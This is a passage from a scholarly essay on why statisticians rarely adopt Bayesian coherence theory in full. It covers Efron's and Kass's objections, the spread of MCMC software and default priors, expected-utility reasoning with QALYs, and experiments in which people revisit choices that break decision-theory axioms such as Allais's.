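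Kass also worried that an analyst who puts background knowledge into a formal prior may oversimplify it, make it look more precise than it is, or ignore what other people believe. He expected Bayesian methods to work well if there is solid knowledge to formalize and if people are willing to take the time to be careful and have enough computing power, but he called these conditions "big 'ifs'".

One way to separate costs from objections of principle is to ask whether a reason would still matter to a statistician with unlimited time and computing power:

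| Reason for not using the whole theory | Who gave it | Would it still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's methods give answers almost automatically | Efron | No |
| Frequentists can solve part of a problem separately | Efron | Hardly |
| Frequentists give more help with building models | Efron | Partly |
| A formal prior can overstate what anyone knows | Kass | Partly |
| Conclusions have to convince people with other opinions | Efron | Yes |
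| Most scientific results are not decisions | Kass | Yes |

The last two reasons support the misdescription reading, but defenders of coherence have answers to both. Efron illustrated the first, the need for objectivity, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which doesn't care how well Pfizer expects its new drug to work and wants objective proof. Pfizer may still rely on its own opinions when it plans research. Coherence theory can allow for this, because it concerns what each party should believe given its own prior, and the FDA has no reason to adopt the prior of a company that wants to sell the drug. The need for objectivity therefore counts more against Savage's hope of basing all of statistics on personal probability than against the claim that each person's own beliefs should be coherent.

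Kass's point is harder to answer. A Bayesian can correctly reply that publishing a sentence about neurons is also an act, with better or worse consequences. But nobody knows how to assign a utility to such a sentence, and scientists seem to manage without one.

A case from particle physics suggests that objections of principle affect which methods people use. Physicists wanted an upper limit for the mass of the neutrino, a particle so light that their best unbiased estimate was negative, at about −1 with a standard error of 1. The simplest frequentist method gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 0.6, but an estimate of −2 would have given an impossible limit below zero. A Bayesian who rules out negative masses and treats all others as equally likely gets a limit of about 1.4. This calculation is trivial, and everyone agreed that a mass cannot be negative. Yet Efron reported in 2004 that,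 after a debate in the physics literature, the favourite method was still a type of confidence interval. The difficulty of computing can't explain this choice, though the physicists may also have found it hard to agree on a prior for the masses above zero.

Practical objections to a theory can't always be separated from objections of principle. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Why I am not a "dualist" in the sense of Sander Greenland* (2013), argues that any theory of applied statistics must deal with human limitations, just as a safety engineer must allow for careless users. By that standard, a theory that is too hard for people to follow is a bad theory of applied statistics, even if it correctly describes an ideal reasoner. Greenland was criticizing significance tests, which he thought had done badly in the health and social sciences, but the standard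 applies equally to Savage's theory.

### Whether statisticians know their own reasons

Statisticians' explanations are less useful as evidence if the methods came first and the reasons later. Kass described such a case from the early days of brain imaging, when psychologists ran many thousands of significance tests at once, ranked the results, and picked a cutoff that gave them suitable findings. Statisticians, including Kass, were indignant. Then other statisticians introduced the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It led to the same procedure, but with a respectable interpretation. Kass was not surprised that the psychologists liked it.

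The same calculation can also have two justifications. Efron's example came from a study comparing two groups of breast cancer tumours with different mutations. He scored each of 3,226 genes by how much its activity differed between the groups, and 36 genes had a score of 83. If no gene really differed, about nine would have had that score by chance, so a biologist who follows up one of the 36 has roughly a 25 percent chance of studying a gene that doesn't differ.

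This reasoning looks purely frequentist, but Efron got much the same answer from Bayes' theorem, after using the scores of all the genes to estimate the prior. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. A biologist who uses the 25 percent figure could describe herself as a frequentist or a Bayesian without changing anything she does.

Statisticians may also follow parts of decision theory without saying so. Kathryn Roeder, a colleague of Kass's who works on genetics, told him, "I violate type I error all the time", meaning that she allows more false alarms than the rules permit. She said she did it because she wanted to find the genes. Expected utility theory recommends this kind of trade-off, since missing a real gene also does harm. She made it by judgement and, at least in Kass's account, without assigning numbers.

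These cases make statisticians' stated reasons weaker evidence for either reading. Someone who says she rejects the Bayesian approach on principle may be doing something close to it, and someone who says she only lacks the time may never have wanted to do it. The two approaches can also give nearly the same answer. For the 22 students, Neyman's 90 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.164 to 0.717, while a Bayesian analysis with a standard default prior gives 0.164 to 0.718. In *On Efron's "Frequentist Accuracy of Bayesian Estimates"*, McKinney (2015) thought that sensible analyses of both kinds agree so often that most of the quarrel is pointless. Efron warned that the correlation is an unusually easy case, and that the two approaches can disagree when there are several other unknowns.

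### What became cheap

To apply Bayes' theorem, a statistician has to add up the probability of the data over every combination of values that the unknowns could take. With one unknown that has 100 possible values, the sum has 100 terms, but with ten such unknowns it has 100^10, or 1 followed by 20 zeros. Before 1990, most Bayesians had to choose models and priors for which someone had found a shortcut to this sum.

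Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities* (1990) that statisticians could avoid the sum by random sampling. The general technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), came from physics. In the simplest version, the computer starts from any combination of values and proposes a small change. It then calculates the ratio of the new combination's posterior probability to the old one's, and the enormous sum cancels out. The computer moves to the new combination if it is more probable, and if it is only a third as probable, moves there a third of the time. After many steps, the share of time spent at each combination approximates its posterior probability. Gelfand and Smith favoured a version called Gibbs sampling, which draws a new value for one unknown at a time while keeping the others fixed.

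Free software soon made the technique available to people who could not program a sampler. A group in Cambridge began developing BUGS in 1989. The user describes the model and the prior, and the program does the sampling. Stan, released in 2012, uses a more efficient method for large models. These programs largely removed the obstacle that Bayesians had complained about and let people use almost any prior they liked, though some calculations remained difficult and the answers are approximate.

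### How far Bayesian methods spread

Wasserman (2008), in *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, looked back on Efron's article, published when Wasserman was a graduate student. Bayesian data analyses were uncommon then, but after MCMC they soon became plentiful in biology, medicine, physics and many other fields. Yet he found that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics, for all the reasons Efron had given.

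The figures below come from surveys that differ in method and period covered. *A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology* (van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, 2017) searched for Bayesian articles in psychology and collected earlier counts from other fields. *The Time Has Come* (2012) reviewed more than 10,000 articles in organizational science and found that Bayesian methods were essentially absent. *Bayesian versus Frequentist approaches in Psychometrics* (Zagaria and Lombardi, 2024) searched a database for words characteristic of Bayesian and frequentist statistics, repeating the same search for every five-year period from 1964 to 2023.

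| Field and period | Bayesian articles | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Health technology assessment, 1973–1998 | 30 | van de Schoot and colleagues |
| Organizational science, 15 journals, 2001–2010 | 42 | van de Schoot and colleagues |
| Medicine and epidemiology, 12 journals, 2005–2013 | 86 | van de Schoot and colleagues |
| Psychology, 1990–2015 | 1,579 | van de Schoot and colleagues |
| An applied statistics journal, about 2012 | roughly a quarter of papers | Efron |
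| Psychometrics, 2019–2023 | 3.42% (frequentist: 3.95%) | Zagaria and Lombardi |

The near tie between the two schools in the last row is misleading. About 93 percent of the papers matched neither search, and a paper that compared both approaches counted only as Bayesian. Zagaria and Lombardi point out that researchers who use ordinary regression rarely say they are frequentists, and they think frequentist methods probably still predominate in psychology as a whole. Their figures are better evidence of a trend than of each school's share. Bayesian papers became more common from the 1980s onwards, before the new software existed, and in the specialist statistical literature the rise was much steeper after 2000.

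The psychology total also includes articles that have little to do with how researchers analyse data. In 631 of the 1,579 articles, or 40 percent, psychologists used Bayesian ideas to model how people perceive, learn or reason. Another 740 were about regression and related models, and some of these were tutorials or simulation studies rather than analyses of real data.

Even with these corrections, many more people calculate posterior probabilities than in 1986, as we would expect on the impracticality reading. Someone who believed that Bayesian calculations misdescribe all good statistical reasoning would instead have expected statisticians to ignore the new software.

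### Which parts of the theory spread

Calculating a posterior is only one part of coherence theory. Cheap computing reduced the cost of the other parts much less, and they spread much less:

| Part of the theory | Effect of MCMC on its cost | Use since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a posterior | Very large reduction | Common, but not dominant |
| A prior that states personal belief | Free choice of priors, but no help in finding one's own | Uncommon; default priors are the rule |
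| Stated utilities | None | Rare in scientific papers |
| Choice by expected utility | Easier once someone has supplied utilities | Mostly in fields that have to make decisions |

Efron estimated in 2012 that a quarter of the papers in the applied statistics journal he edited used Bayes' theorem, and that most of these did not begin with genuine prior information. They generally used default priors, which statisticians design to influence the result as little as possible. In his 2004 address, Efron had described a strong movement over the previous twenty years away from the subjective priors of the older Bayesian school and towards "uninformative" ones. He thought MCMC had made the change easier, but that Bayesians made it mainly because they wanted to compete with frequentists in real applications, where scientists have to convince sceptical colleagues.

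Lindley complained in 1986 that statisticians mistook a parody for the real theory. Much of what spread after 1990 resembles the parody. Statisticians added a vague prior to their existing models and often judged the result by frequentist standards. Lindsey (1999) thought that people who did this were essentially frequentists. Kass, who was more sympathetic, called the "Bayesian revolution" a misnomer. He thought most people who run Markov chains are essentially computing maximum likelihood estimates. Fisher had recommended these estimates, which are the values that make the data most probable, in the 1920s.

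Bayesians' choice of priors after MCMC is the best evidence here for the misdescription reading. Before MCMC, a Bayesian might have chosen a prior only because the mathematics required it. Afterwards she could use nearly any prior, including a rough version of her own opinion, with little extra work. If statisticians had wanted to be coherent all along, more of them should have started using priors that expressed their opinions, but Bayesians moved towards priors that nobody believed.

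But another explanation is what Gelman calls the "Bayesian cringe", the feeling that one has to apologize for using prior information. In *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* (2025), he admitted that he and his co-authors use flat priors all the time in their textbooks and get results he wouldn't really believe. He doesn't defend this as good reasoning, and says that he is getting better at using informative priors and that Bayesian methods still have some maturing to do. (Even his better priors need not be coherent in Savage's sense, since he treats them as soft constraints on a model.) If other Bayesians feel the same, they use default priors out of habit and embarrassment, and their practice is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears.

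### Other explanations for the pattern

Besides cost and principle, training affects which methods people use. In the blog post *if you're already using sophisticated non-Bayesian methods* (2013), Gelman suggested that Bayesian statistics can be a revelation to people who have only learned hypothesis testing, but is just one more option for those who already use the advanced frequentist methods of Efron and others. He suggested that this may be why many methodologists in psychology are so keen on it. Bayesian methods may therefore have spread in psychology partly because psychologists' old methods served them badly.

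Journals and departments have conventions too, and these don't all favour frequentists. Some Bayesians have complained that referees could reject a useful paper because its method was not coherent enough, and that people in strictly Bayesian departments put their careers at risk by using other methods. Regulators also affect the choice of method. The FDA does not forbid priors, and it issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010, but a company still has to persuade the agency that its prior is fair. It can avoid that argument by using a default prior or no prior at all.

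The greatest remaining difficulty is finding out what one believes and values. A doctor can't use software to find out whether she considers a drug 20 or 40 percent likely to work. Lindley himself complained that even specialists in probability had hardly studied how to measure people's probabilities. An advocate of the impracticality reading can therefore say that computing made the calculations easier but not this task, and that people adopted the part of the theory that had become easier to apply.

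This defence is fair, but it makes the reading harder to test. Computing was not the main obstacle to the whole theory, so the 30 percent probability used in the earlier calculation for continued neglect if the theory is right seems too low for priors and utilities. A figure of 70 percent seems closer, and their continued neglect should therefore lower confidence in the theory only a little.

### Expected utility in health economics

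Utilities provide a further test because their use has spread in health economics, even though they are hard to measure there too. Health economists routinely put numbers on outcomes and compare treatments by their expected results. In psychology, however, Van de Schoot and colleagues sorted the Bayesian articles into eight categories, and none was for choosing actions by expected utility.

Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One year in full health counts as 1. To find the value of a year with some illness, researchers may ask members of the public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. If the answer is seven, each year with the illness counts as 0.7.

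Suppose a new drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the old one. The evidence leaves a 70 percent chance that it adds 0.8 QALYs and a 30 percent chance that it takes away 0.1. The expected gain is

0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53 QALYs.

If the health service is willing to pay £30,000 for a QALY, this gain is worth £15,900, and the service should buy the drug. At £20,000 per QALY the gain is worth only £10,600, and the service should not buy it. The calculation includes the 30 percent chance that the new drug is worse, but that chance alone doesn't determine the decision. A statistician who insisted on significance at the 5 percent level would probably have kept the old drug in both cases. The economist Karl Claxton argued in 1999 that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

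Health services had practical reasons to accept this approach. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, has to recommend for or against treatments for very different diseases, all paid for from the same budget. It needs a common unit to compare them, and it can require companies to submit their evidence in that form. Researchers also measure the values once, with standard questionnaires, and reuse them for hundreds of decisions, so the cost per decision is small.

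So the difficulty of measuring utilities didn't stop people from using them when they had to make the same kind of decision repeatedly and justify it publicly. This fits the impracticality reading, since people measured utilities where the benefit justified the effort. It also fits Kass's view that decision theory suits choices between treatments better than it suits most of science. But even health economists have adopted only part of coherence theory. Their utilities are survey averages that don't describe any one person's preferences, and NICE's committees can also consider factors that the calculation leaves out.

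Researchers in other fields are still trying to borrow the method. Hopkins (2025), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions*, offers sports scientists a spreadsheet that turns a posterior distribution into an expected utility, partly with ideas from health economics. It gives an effect 2 points if it is small, 4 if it is moderate and so on, and counts harm more heavily than benefit. In one of his examples, an intervention probably helps but has about a 20 percent chance of doing harm. If harm counts five times as much as benefit, the expected utility is about 0.6 points. If they count equally, it is about 1.9. From the same data, a coach who wants a net benefit of at least 1 point would reject the intervention under the first weighting and adopt it under the second. Hopkins warns that nobody has validated his scale, and he tells users to check how much their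 decision depends on such choices.

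## Experiments that show people the axioms

If Lindley was right that most statisticians never examined the axioms, few of them ever took Savage's test of considered refusal. Since the 1960s, however, experimenters have given versions of it to other people, mostly students. They look for choices that break an axiom, explain the conflict, and let people choose again. Those who then correct their choices were making mistakes by their own standards, as defenders of coherence would expect, but a refusal to change from someone who understands the explanation is evidence against the axiom.

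### Savage's second thoughts

Many of these experiments use some form of the Allais problem. Many people prefer gamble A, which gives 1 million for certain, to gamble B, which gives a 10 percent chance of 5 million, an 89 percent chance of 1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer gamble D, a 10 percent chance of 5 million, to gamble C, an 11 percent chance of 1 million.

Write u(1) for the utility of 1 million, and so on. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the two choices mean that

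A over B: u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

D over C: 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

Now subtract 0.89 u(1) from both sides of the first line and 0.89 u(0) from both sides of the second:

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

These contradict each other, so no utility function fits choosing both A and D, however cautious the person is. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1, a cautious person with u(1) = 0.95 should choose A and C, and a bolder one with u(1) = 0.80 should choose B and D.

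Savage did so when Allais put the problem to him. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, which uses prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, he admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers. But he laid the gambles out as numbered tickets and saw that his choice would make no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up. He therefore asked what he would want if he knew the ticket was one of the first 11. In both situations, the choice was whether to give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred to keep the $500,000, so he changed his second choice from D to C.

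Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. He has made a mistake, even though how much he likes radios is up to him.

People who side with Allais reply that winning nothing is worse under B than under D. Someone who chose B and drew ticket 1 gave up a guaranteed million, while someone who chose D would probably have won nothing anyway. A defender of expected utility can accept this and count "nothing, after turning down a million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes the axiom much weaker, because one could reconcile almost any pair of choices with it by describing the outcomes in more detail.

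### Arguing with people who break an axiom

Kenneth MacCrimmon published the first experiment of this kind in 1968. He gave business executives problems that tend to make people break the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. The discussions suggested that people find some axioms, such as transitivity, convincing and want to correct themselves. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points out that the early studies were small, paid people little or nothing for their choices, and often let the experimenter guide the conversation. An executive could have agreed with MacCrimmon just to be polite.

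Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation in 1974. They gave 29 people hypothetical Allais and Ellsberg problems, then showed them arguments for and against their choices. Few people changed their minds, and violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common response to the Allais problem. The result became famous, even though a sample of 29 is too small for much statistical analysis.

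In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse reported a larger version, in which 147 people from the University of Osnabrück's list of volunteers played for real money. Everyone first made 30 choices between lotteries, and two of those choices formed an Allais problem. The 60 people who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument, and the 87 who had obeyed it read Allais's. When everyone made those two choices again, 61 people broke the principle, so the share stayed at about 41 percent.

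However, 32 of the 147 people switched to obeying the principle and 33 switched to breaking it. At first, about half of the violators made the choices that Allais had defended. The rest made the opposite pair, which suggests carelessness, since nobody has a good argument for that pair. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators made Allais's choices. Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to break the principle.

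Their figures can also be read less favourably. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it (53 percent), and Allais's persuaded 31 of 87 (36 percent). Among those who kept their position after reading the case against it, 54 held to the sure-thing principle and 17 to Allais's choices. Everyone read an argument before choosing again, so we also can't tell how many would have switched without one.

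Slovic and Tversky's study also inspired the understanding/acceptance principle: the better people understand a correct norm, the more they tend to follow it. If the principle holds, an experimenter can find out which of two rival norms is correct by seeing which one gains support as people's understanding improves. Stanovich and West (1999) tested the principle in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* by checking whether students with higher cognitive ability and a more reflective style gave the textbook answers more often, and whether students moved towards those answers after reading arguments for both sides. The principle explained the results on several tasks but failed on some problems in which people had to combine a general statistic with a description of a particular case.

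Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle: I understand it, but don't accept it*, saw little evidence that the principle could settle disputes between normative theories. Another reply, *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences* (2001), rejects the whole approach on the ground that norms are justified by analysis rather than consensus. This is Hume's objection again, and it shows only that such experiments can't prove a norm. But Hardman's doubt is reasonable, because able students may also be better at guessing which answer a professor wants.

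### Letting people choose the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid the problem of authority by letting people choose their own rules. They described six axioms to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, if you chose blue over orange and orange over green, your choice between blue and green would automatically be blue. People could use the rule or make the choice themselves, and either way they might receive the resulting prize.

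To test whether people would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each real axiom with a "control axiom" that had the opposite conclusion. For example, where transitivity requires choosing blue over green, its control requires choosing green over blue. People let the real axioms determine their choices about 85 percent of the time, and the controls only about 10 percent of the time.

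The same people then made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies that had produced violations. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had endorsed. People could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything alone. Across the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent, dropped the axiom in 13 percent and left the conflict in place in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck took this as evidence that violations are often mistakes, although they warned against generalizing from their lotteries.

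Their experiment includes two axioms related to the sure-thing principle. The first, independence in its usual form, requires that anyone who prefers lottery P to lottery Q also prefer a coin toss between P and some third lottery to a coin toss between Q and that same lottery, and likewise for other odds. Eighty-three percent of participants endorsed this axiom, and 75 percent of those who did broke it at least once, which produced 96 conflicts. People corrected their choices in 34 percent of the conflicts, dropped the axiom in 16 percent, and did nothing in 47 percent.

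The second is branch independence, which is closer to Savage's own wording because it concerns replacing a part that two lotteries share with a different shared part. Of the 82 percent who endorsed the axiom, 24 percent broke it. They corrected their choices in 55 percent of cases and never simply dropped the axiom. This is the most favourable result for Savage, but it comes from only 22 violations, all on a single question.

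Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, and the result was worse for their interpretation. When people had endorsed independence but broken it, they changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases. The rate was the same for the control axiom. So some of the apparent corrections in this group may show only that people tend to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

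### Why the results differ

After reading an argument against their own answers, Humphrey and Kruse's participants judged the sure-thing principle as applied to two particular choices, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants judged a diagram about circles. An abstract rule like this can sound convincing because no tempting exception comes to mind, just as many people will agree that one should never lie until someone describes a case where lying seems right. But a rule is supposed to hold in general, and someone who thinks only about losing a million may not notice what else she gives up by rejecting the rule.

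The control axioms let Nielsen and Rehbeck measure blind agreement, but they may also have affected the results, because a sensible rule looks better next to an obviously silly one. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at the University of Bonn without the controls and called the rules "choice assistants". Endorsement of branch independence was only 40 percent, compared with 82 percent at Ohio State. Endorsement of stochastic dominance, which requires people to choose the lottery with better chances of good prizes, was 83 percent, compared with 90 percent. The Bonn experiment differed in other ways too, including more precise explanations of the rules, so the missing controls may not account for the whole difference.

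Herweg and colleagues also let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, only people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it could revise. This leaves out anyone who rejected the axiom from the start, and their rejection might be the best evidence against it.

Their main analysis covers 237 people and four axioms, which gives 948 combinations of a person and an axiom. They called a violation a mistake if the person corrected the choices and endorsed the axiom in the end. They called it intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and did not endorse it in the end. About 59 percent of the combinations involved no violation, and another 16 percent fitted neither description. Of the remaining 240 combinations, 70 percent were intentional violations.

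This figure depends heavily on who is counted. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. Neither count is neutral, and Herweg and colleagues' definition of an intentional violation also covers someone who preferred to make her own choices, or did not understand the diagram, and then changed nothing. Only about 49 of the intentional cases (29 percent) involved people who had endorsed the axiom and later dropped it, and these are the clearest rejections in the study.

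Complexity may explain more of the disagreement. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time and weighted each person equally, because the original analysis gave more weight to people with many violations. They tested whether people corrected their choices more often to fit a real axiom than to fit its control. The difference was clear for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second axiom, someone who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie should not switch to salad because the pie has run out. For the other four axioms, including independence, they found no reliable difference.

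Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. On average, people corrected 21 percent of their violations of the real axiom and 7 percent of their violations of the control. The difference confirms that the axiom has some appeal, but most violations remained, and 51 percent of people had endorsed the control. They did not test transitivity again, so their finding about it comes only from the Ohio State data.

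Bayle and colleagues suggested that people correct violations of the simple axioms because they can see what went wrong. Independence, branch independence and dominance involve lotteries whose prizes are lotteries, at least in Nielsen and Rehbeck's diagrams, which makes them harder to think about. But Bayle and colleagues also wrote that violations of independence are better understood as rejection of the axiom. These explanations conflict, since someone who can't see that she has broken a rule hasn't rejected it.

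### The axioms one by one

The table compares the results for individual axioms. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify.

| Axiom | Endorsed at the start, Herweg and colleagues | Violations corrected, Nielsen and Rehbeck | Corrected more often than control, Bayle and colleagues | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, initial endorsers only |
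|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | not tested | 78% | Yes | not tested | not tested |
| Transitivity | 68% | 66% | Yes | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 79% | No | 75% | 45% |
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 29% | No | 45% | 13% |
| Independence | not tested | 34% | No | not tested | not tested |
| Branch independence | 40% | 55% | No | 91% | 63% |

A "no" in the fourth column can also mean that there were too few data. For consistency, Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded only seven violations of the control, too few to distinguish statistically between its correction rate and even a high rate for the real axiom. The two teams also tested different axioms under this name, since consistency at Ohio State meant making the same choice whenever the same pair of lotteries came up, while in Bonn it meant treating two lotteries alike if they offered the same chances of the same prizes.

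**Transitivity.** The results seem to conflict here, but the two teams used different lotteries. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity problems, one option was clearly better than the others, so a violation was probably a slip. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that might give people a reason for going round in a circle. In one problem, the prizes in euros depended on which of three events happened:

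| Lottery | Event 1 (40%) | Event 2 (30%) | Event 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Someone who hates regret may choose Y over X to avoid missing the 14 in event 2, and Z over Y to avoid getting 3 when she could have had 9. But she may also choose X over Z, because she would regret missing 24 most. In 1991, other experimenters gave 100 people the same problem with smaller prizes, and 21 of them made this cycle of choices.

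She can give a reason for each choice, unlike the man who paid for a series of swaps that took him from cocoa back to cocoa. But a trader could still take her money in the same way, at least if she considers each swap separately. Among the Bonn participants who had endorsed transitivity, intentional violations were about as common as mistakes. The experiments therefore support transitivity as a rule for ordinary cases, but they don't show that everyone accepts it when regret affects the choice.

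Stochastic dominance was the most popular axiom in both experiments, and few theorists would give it up. It is weaker than the idea of a dominated strategy, because the better lottery need not give a better result in every event. In one problem from Bonn, the first lottery offered a 42 percent chance of €9 and a 20 percent chance of €30. The second offered the same chance of €30 but only a 38 percent chance of €9. The first is better on these figures, but in one event, which had a 20 percent chance, it paid nothing and the second paid €30. A person who fears regret might therefore choose the second.

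In Bonn, 52 percent of people broke this axiom at least once when the display showed which prizes went together. Another 112 people saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and chances, and none of them broke it. For the other axioms, the display made little difference to the share of intentional violations.

The evidence that people reject an axiom after considering it is strongest for independence and the sure-thing principle. Violations persisted after people were given arguments in 1974 and 2024, and most of the clear violations of branch independence in Bonn were intentional, even among people who had first endorsed it. At Ohio State, by contrast, there were few violations of branch independence, and the people who committed them either corrected their choices or did nothing.

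None of these recent experiments tests completeness, the axiom that people must be able to compare any two options. They make people choose between two lotteries or accept the option a rule selects, so someone who finds the lotteries incomparable has no way to show it. This is a serious gap, because a statistician who declines to state a precise prior or utility may be rejecting only completeness.

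### Rejection or failure to understand

People who persist in violating an axiom may have rejected it, but they may also be confused or tired. Experimenters can't tell which from persistence alone, as the results for dominance show. At Ohio State, people left 49 percent of their dominance violations in place, slightly more than for independence. Fear of regret can hardly be the reason, because the display they saw did not show which prizes went together. They had endorsed dominance in the abstract and probably did not see how it applied to their choices.

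Some people may also have left conflicts in place because they were tired. In one variant, Nielsen and Rehbeck charged people $1 for choosing without the rule, so more people endorsed the rules and had more conflicts to revise. Participants left 33 percent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise and 65 percent at the last. Their views of the axioms seem unlikely to have changed that much within an hour.

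If confusion is the main problem, simpler explanations should help. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tried this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The experimenters split independence into six simpler axioms. Under one of them, people should make the same choice when two descriptions of an investment give the same overall chance of each outcome. The experimenters showed students pairs of choices that broke an axiom and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. As a check, they also asked about consistent pairs.

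Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of inconsistent choices fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent, and the share of circular choices from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. Students revised inconsistent choices 46 percent of the time but consistent ones only 1.9 percent of the time, so they were not simply changing their answers whenever someone asked. They may still have guessed what the experimenters wanted, and no money depended on their choices.

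Support for one of the six axioms, Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals, did not increase. This axiom concerns whether people may judge an outcome by comparing it with something that might have happened instead. Allais's supporters make this comparison when they say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. Students therefore seem to have accepted most of independence once they understood it, but resisted the part that Allais's supporters had a reason to reject.

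This is better evidence of considered rejection than a total across all the axioms. It also partly supports Savage, since many violations disappeared when someone explained them clearly. Gilboa's test, whether people regret a choice after hearing the analysis, therefore gives different results for different parts of the same axiom.

Experimenters could learn more by asking people for their reasons. Mongin (2019) describes a few papers from the 1970s, inspired by Allais, that developed ways to find out why people chose as they did and drew conclusions about rationality from the answers. He recommends that decision theorists consider reviving this neglected method. A person who explains that she would regret losing a guaranteed million gives a reason others can examine, whereas someone who says that a 10 percent chance of 5 million is "about the same" as an 11 percent chance of 1 million may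 only have misread the numbers.

### From students to statisticians

In these experiments, students choose between lotteries whose probabilities the experimenter has stated. Statisticians argued mainly about where the probabilities should come from, and whether a hypothesis should have one at all. The experiments are therefore evidence about expected utility and the axioms behind it, but not about whether Efron was right to be wary of priors. Someone could agree with Allais about lotteries and still use Bayes' theorem for every scientific problem, or do the reverse.

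Training might help statisticians see more quickly why the usual Allais choices conflict with the independence axiom, but it is less clear that it would also make them accept the axiom. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Those with below-average scores corrected their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores corrected their choices in 27 percent and dropped the axiom in 30 percent. If the understanding/acceptance principle applied here, the better reasoners should have favoured the axiom more. But this is one result about one axiom, and doing well on a few puzzles is not the same as having worked with probability for years.

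Experts who have considered the problem at length also disagree. Savage changed his choice, Allais did not, and some of the decision theorists whom Ellsberg questioned kept to choices that violated the sure-thing principle. Unlike the students, these experts had reputations to defend.

The experiments are more useful for judging Lindley's explanation that statisticians neglected the theory because they never examined its axioms. If more statisticians had examined them, they would probably have accepted transitivity for most purposes, and some would have been persuaded to accept the sure-thing principle. Others would probably have rejected that principle after hearing Savage's argument, as a minority of the students did. Ignorance of the axioms therefore probably does not explain all of the neglect, even if it was the immediate reason most statisticians carried on as before.

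To learn more about statisticians, an experimenter would have to use problems from their own work, such as whether to stop a clinical trial early. She could explain which axiom their usual method breaks, show them what a coherent statistician would do, and give them as much time as they wanted. Those who still preferred their own method could say whether they objected to the axiom, to the prior, or to stating a utility at all.

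## What incoherent statistical practice costs

If statisticians were wrong to neglect coherence theory, its defenders should be able to identify the resulting loss. Experiments on the axioms can't settle this, because someone who sticks to Allais's choices may lose nothing she cares about. In statistics, one can calculate the loss. The standard example is fixed-level testing, which gives every test the same probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, usually 5 percent, regardless of the study's size.

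### A coin and two instruments

David Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, imagined a scientist who chooses at random between a precise and an imprecise measurement. In a version with simple numbers, a quantity is either 0 or 1, and she wants to test the hypothesis that it is 0. She tosses a fair coin to choose between two instruments, and she knows which one she used. Both have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the coarse instrument and 0.25 for the fine one.

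The level of a test is the probability of rejecting 0 when the quantity is 0, and its power is the probability of rejecting 0 when the quantity is 1. A normal variable has a 5 percent chance of landing more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. A 5 percent test therefore rejects 0 when the coarse instrument reads above 1.645 or the fine one reads above 0.411. If Z is a standard normal variable, the power is

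Coarse: P(Z > 1.645 − 1) ≈ 0.26

Fine: P(Z > 1.645 − 4) ≈ 0.99

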